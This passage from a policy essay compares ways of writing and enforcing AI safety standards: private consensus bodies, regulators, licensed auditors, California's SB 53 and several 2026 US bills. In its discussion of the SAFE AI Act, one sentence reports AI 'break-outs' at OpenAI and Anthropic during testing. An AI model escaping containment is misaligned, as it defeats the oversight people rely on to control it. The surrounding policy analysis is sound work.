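| Pass marks on a particular test | 95 per cent of dangerous requests refused | Whenever the test changes |
| Limits on harm in use | Share of melanomas missed | When medicine or public expectations change |

A clause could separate them like this:

> For every test, the developer shall report the model version, prompts, tools, number of attempts, computing effort, active safeguards and grading method. The developer shall use the tests in the current edition of Annex A. The editors of Annex A shall review it every three months and may replace a test without reopening the rest of this standard.

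This would keep the slow procedure for the parts that can be updated slowly. It would also give the annex's editors a lot of power, since changing a test could decide which models pass. Developers would have little time to prepare. Running the old and new tests side by side for one edition would help keep scores comparable, at some extra cost.

Rules about fields and procedures still have the weakness of any process standard, which is that an unsafe product can comply with them. A developer could run every test in the annex, truthfully report that its chatbot gave usable weapon instructions in 40 per cent of attempts, and still release the chatbot. Publishing the result might put off customers or alert a regulator, but it wouldn't stop the release.

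A pass mark would close that gap, but a badly chosen one could make matters worse by giving a dangerous model official approval. If nobody can yet justify a particular pass mark, the standard can still require someone other than the developer to decide, before release, whether the results are acceptable and to publish the reasons. This rule could stay the same as the tests changed, and complete paperwork alone would not be enough for an unsafe model to meet it.

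## Legal and policy arguments over who should write AI safety standards

For someone other than the developer to decide whether an AI model's test results are acceptable, a legislature has to choose who decides and whose rules they apply. Most current laws and bills divide this work between government and private organisations. Legal scholars disagree about how much of it should be private.

### A second-best case for private standards

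Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for leaving the content of AI standards to voluntary consensus bodies, though they don't claim this is ideal. An ideal system would answer to voters, employ the best experts, adapt quickly and give companies specific instructions, but these aims conflict. For example, procedures that make an institution accountable also slow it down. Mueller and Yoo therefore compare consensus bodies and regulators as they are, on four grounds.

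Mueller and Yoo first argue that companies are free to ignore a private standard. Several standards can compete, and companies can adopt the one that works. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers and phones to local networks, but Wi-Fi, which was faster and had a longer range, won. Standards bodies compete too. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, grew tired of the IETF's debates and helped to found a separate consortium for web standards. A regulator, by contrast, can force everyone to use a bad standard. One of their examples of a bad choice is the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device with built-in access for the police, which the government abandoned after a researcher found security flaws. But private buyers were free to refuse the chip, and mostly did, so the example shows a government choosing badly but not forcing everyone to use its choice.

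The weakness of this argument is that competition rewards whatever adopters want. Wi-Fi buyers wanted a fast connection for themselves, but a test for dangerous behaviour mostly protects others, so companies might choose whichever body demands least. Mueller and Yoo reply that companies that choose the weaker of two standards will still fear new regulation, lawsuits under existing law and public anger. The first two pressures come from the state, and the threat of regulation works only if companies believe it. Lawsuits can also make standards worse, as they did when Cheit's grain committee avoided a precise limit on dust. Public anger seems the weakest pressure, since few customers will know which testing standard a chatbot's developer follows.

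Mueller and Yoo's second argument is that an agency would struggle to hire enough specialists. New AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, and someone who understands medical AI may know little about self-driving cars. One objection is that the specialists' employers can use this expertise for their own benefit, for instance by supporting a requirement that small rivals can't afford to meet. Mueller and Yoo answer that regulators are also open to industry influence, citing a study which found that industry groups had 170 times as many informal contacts with the US Environmental Protection Agency as public interest groups did. They add that chip makers, cloud companies and model developers want different things. Their interests do differ on prices and patents, but all of them might still prefer a cheap safety test.

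Mueller and Yoo's better proposal is to change the voting rules to require consensus within each group on a committee. Under ordinary consensus rules, if 15 of a committee's 100 members represented civil society, the other 85 could approve a standard that nearly all 15 opposed, provided they had made a real effort to resolve the objections. Requiring consensus within each group would protect the 15, but it would also give every group, including the developers, a veto, and the committee would probably take longer.

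That complicates Mueller and Yoo's third argument, which is about speed. European officials spent more than a year drafting an AI law for systems with a single purpose, and had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. The final Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ calculations. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly matched leading Western ones with much less computing, which suggested that such thresholds might soon miss dangerous models. Mueller and Yoo think companies are less likely to be surprised by technology they are building.

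Knowing about a change early doesn't guarantee a quick standard. The first European standard for the AI Act took more than three years. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that a committee can also move too soon, citing OSI, but reply that private bodies can redesign their own procedures more freely than agencies can. CEN and CENELEC changed theirs in 2025, but partly by postponing their answers to objections. Setting a computing threshold also decides whom the law covers, and a legislature or regulator would have to make that decision even if a committee wrote every test.

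Companies anywhere can adopt a private standard, whereas a regulator's authority usually ends at the border. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI needs global uniformity less than the internet does, and that a treaty might remove conflicts between national laws more effectively than private standards if countries could agree on one. They doubt that countries would, since talks on data and privacy have stalled for years. But governments also compete for influence inside private bodies. According to a Wall Street Journal report they cite, Chinese companies' representatives were expected to prove they had voted for a Huawei candidate in an election at 3GPP, a mobile phone standards body. Mueller and Yoo would give governments a formal advisory role, and argue that political conflict would be worse if governments ran the process. Regulators can still reject an international standard that doesn't fit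 their law, as the European Commission did with ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Act defines risk differently.

Mueller and Yoo's case is strongest against a regulator that writes every detail alone. They say little about most mixed arrangements, although they propose one themselves. Under their proposal, the government would punish companies that falsely claimed to follow a standard, stop anticompetitive behaviour on committees and threaten to intervene if standards were too weak. They also criticise ISO and IEC for giving independent experts no direct way to take part and for charging 199 Swiss francs (about $250) for ISO/IEC 42001.

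### Rules that people have to buy

Opponents of private standard-setting object to weak enforcement and to industry's influence on committees, which is hard to measure in Europe. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes an accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that wants mandatory audits, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

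A different complaint is that unelected committees write rules with legal effects and then sell them. The EU's Court of Justice considered this on 5 March 2024, in a case brought by two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know. The Commission had refused to give them copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing products for nickel, in order to protect CEN's commercial interests, and a lower EU court had agreed. The Court of Justice overruled them both. It held that harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them because people must be able to find out what the law requires.

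The ruling covered only documents that the Commission holds, and the court did not decide whether a harmonised standard can be under copyright. But by the same reasoning, people should be able to read EN 18286 now that the Commission has cited it. Standards bodies worry about losing income, and in December 2024 ISO and IEC sued the Commission over the release of standards based on theirs. In 2023 a US federal appeals court reached a similar result for a different reason. It allowed Public.Resource.Org to post standards that governments had written into law, because copyright law permits this kind of non-commercial use.

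Free access to standards lets a rejected job applicant find out which rules a screening system had to follow, but it gives the applicant no say in those rules, so it answers only part of the democratic objection. Government authorship would not fully answer it either, because agency officials are also unelected, although they have to respond to public comments and defend their rules in court.

### When the company's paperwork becomes the standard

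Regulators and committees may both fail to produce a usable standard in time. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that the regulated company then writes the standard by default. Suppose a law requires a benefits agency's fraud detector to be "accurate", but no official text sets an acceptable rate of false accusations. The agency or its supplier picks a rate and records why. When someone sues, the court looks for a benchmark and finds only that record. Later companies may copy this private choice, and it gradually becomes what the law means in practice.

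In American employment law, for example, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans hiring practices that cause unjustified racial or sexual disparities, but it doesn't define an unjustified disparity. Federal agencies issued guidelines for this in 1978, designed for written aptitude tests. They treat a group's selection rate as suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer accepts 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70 per cent of the men's, and the employer may have to show that the test predicts performance at work. An AI tool is harder to assess because its supplier may retrain it after the study that justified it. No agency has written equivalent guidelines for AI, so employers and suppliers are working out their own.

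Two of the article's other examples are less convincing. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to select claims, and Just Security suggests that a published limit on errors would have forced an earlier correction. Such a limit might have helped, but officials were also demanding full repayment for small mistakes, which no standard for the algorithm would have stopped. Canada's AI bill left most of its content to later regulations, and critics complained that they could not judge rules that did not yet exist. The bill lapsed in 2025 when Parliament's session ended, so this criticism was at most part of the reason it failed.

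Courts also don't have to accept an industry's practice. In 1932 a US appeals court found tugboat owners at fault for not having working radios, although most tugs had none. A judge could likewise decide that a company's error rate was too high even if all its competitors had the same rate. But an error rate is harder to judge than whether a tug needs a radio, and the company will usually know far more about the system than the person suing it.

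The Just Security article proposes checking whether a regulator can use an AI rule to compare a company's system with something other than the company's own choices. ISO/IEC 42001 would mostly fail this check because each organisation sets its own criteria for testing. The article also recommends that lawyers and engineers draft each provision together. The AI Act shows the need for this because it requires human oversight and accuracy in separate provisions without explaining what a provider should do if people cannot effectively oversee the most accurate system.

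### Tests that people mistake for standards

In the absence of agreed standards, companies publish test results, often in language that makes the tests sound like such standards. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, argue that this language gives the tests authority they haven't earned. People trust standards partly because experts and affected groups have argued over them and tried to reach agreement. But a company can write an AI evaluation by itself, choose when to use it and publish the score as evidence of safety.

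AI also differs from most products in that testing comes before agreement on what is acceptable. Someone publishes a test, and a good score comes to stand for safety or fairness before anyone has agreed what those words should mean. If a developer reports that its chatbot gave biased answers to 2 per cent of questions, someone has already decided which answers count as biased, which groups and languages to include, and perhaps that 2 per cent is low. Those are political choices as well as technical ones. Abdu and Jacobs add that companies which write such tests gain a reputation as experts on the social problem being tested, such as child safety or election misinformation.

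Abdu and Jacobs draw their evidence from company websites, government documents and testimony, so it shows how people talk about tests better than how much that talk changes policy. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI testing was in its infancy compared with the testing of cars and aircraft, and asked for funding for measurement research. Abdu and Jacobs treat this as an argument for delaying regulation. But Amodei said the research was needed to make a system of testing and auditing effective, so his testimony can also be read as an argument for such a system.

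Abdu and Jacobs want agreed standards to come before evaluations, with domain experts and the public represented in writing both. Tests of advanced models go out of date too quickly for each one to go through a full consensus process, but the public could still help decide what a test must measure and how much danger is acceptable.

### Who writes, who checks and who can overrule

The words "public" and "private" hide a lot of variation, because writing a standard, checking compliance and correcting a bad standard are separate jobs. Three mixed designs divide them as follows:

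| Design | Who writes | Who checks | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit standards board | A specialist board | Private auditors, whom the board inspects | A government agency that approves the board's standards |
| Licensed private overseers | Each overseer proposes its methods, within government minimums | The overseer | A regulator that can withdraw the licence |
| Consensus standard with a backstop | A consensus body | Companies, certifiers or inspectors | A regulator that can replace an inadequate standard |

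American accounting uses the first design. The profession wrote its own auditing standards until 2002, when Congress responded to the Enron and WorldCom scandals by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes standards for auditing listed companies and inspects the auditors. The SEC, the financial regulator, appoints the board's members and approves its standards. The board began by temporarily adopting the profession's standards, but some remained in force for more than twenty years. An AI board could also start quickly by borrowing private standards, but it would need a deadline for reviewing them. Its task would be harder, because an auditor can compare a company's books with its bank statements, while no comparable record shows whether a model is safe.

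*July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that White House officials were considering a similar arrangement, in which a body based on FINRA would vet advanced models. FINRA is the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July and since revised, sets out the second design in detail:

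1. An organisation that wants to assess AI developers submits a plan with its proposed tests and methods, and explains how it will keep them up to date.
2. A new official in the Commerce Department grants a licence if the organisation is independent of the AI industry and its plan is adequate.
3. Each of the largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, has to hire a licensed organisation.
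4. The organisation examines the developer's safety measures and can see its unredacted records at any time. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk.
5. The official withdraws the licence if the organisation's methods become obsolete, or if it approves models that turn out to be inadequately protected.

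Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praised the bill for letting competing organisations improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. This is an advantage because tests become outdated so quickly. However, developers hire their own assessors, so an assessor may win customers by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage this, but because disasters are rare, a lenient assessor could go unnoticed for years unless the government also tests some models.

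The July bill precisely defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. But its definition of "acceptable" protection is vague, requiring that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two assessors could agree that a model had a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and disagree about whether faster medical research justified that risk. The bill would therefore leave the main political decision to private organisations unless the regulator's minimum requirements settled it.

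It is also rigid about whom it covers. Like the European threshold, the American one is based on computing power, and is set at more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the official could raise this number but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, the regulator would need a new law to reach them.

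The drawbar clause and CALEA both used the third design, naming an agency that could intervene. Mueller and Yoo's version is weaker because it would rely on a general threat of regulation.

### What California requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law names no particular standard and sets no maximum level of risk, leaving these decisions to the developer, so it does not fit any of the three designs. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, including for breaking its own framework.

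This is close to what Just Security describes, except that the legislature did it deliberately. The company's own document becomes binding on it. This makes safety promises enforceable and lets the public read them, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A developer may later weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification. The reference to outside standards could gradually make the law stricter, because a developer that ignored a widely accepted test would have to defend the omission, but few such tests exist now.

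### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals for advanced AI that Congress had in early December 2026, none of which was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have replaced parts of California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

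| Proposal | Who sets the safety requirements | Who tests | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations | Government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator runs the evaluation system | Independent organisations | Developer needs approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government can block a dangerous model |

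The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a purely regulator-led process. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which matters because the 2026 break-outs at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during testing. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. Mueller and Yoo's argument about salaries applies most strongly here, because the government would need many more expert testers. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem. A standards committee might well take longer, but developers' models could change several times in either case.

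Even a strict law can depend on private testers. Under the MONITOR Act, the government would decide whether each model could be released, using assessments by independent organisations. The quality of those decisions would depend on how far the regulator trusted the organisations' methods and whether it could check them. Meanwhile, the White House has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

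### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would require outside organisations to assess developers for catastrophic risks. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that these organisations would certify themselves, without needing a licence or having to meet government standards. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

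To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the views of the department or the outside assessors. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, objected that the draft did not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

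In June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and lifted the controls only at the end of the month. A company with that experience could reasonably want a court to protect it from arbitrary orders, though Hashim thinks Anthropic put that protection ahead of public safety. The July FRONTIER Act offers a compromise. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model without first going to court, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless renewed. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This seems better suited to a danger that could cause harm before a trial is held.

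Hashim credits the draft with improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. The draft draws harsher criticism because it would override state laws such as SB 53 and stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Because the federal regulator also could not write standards, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Purser argued that a law which displaces state safety rules should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, responded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He also suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms.
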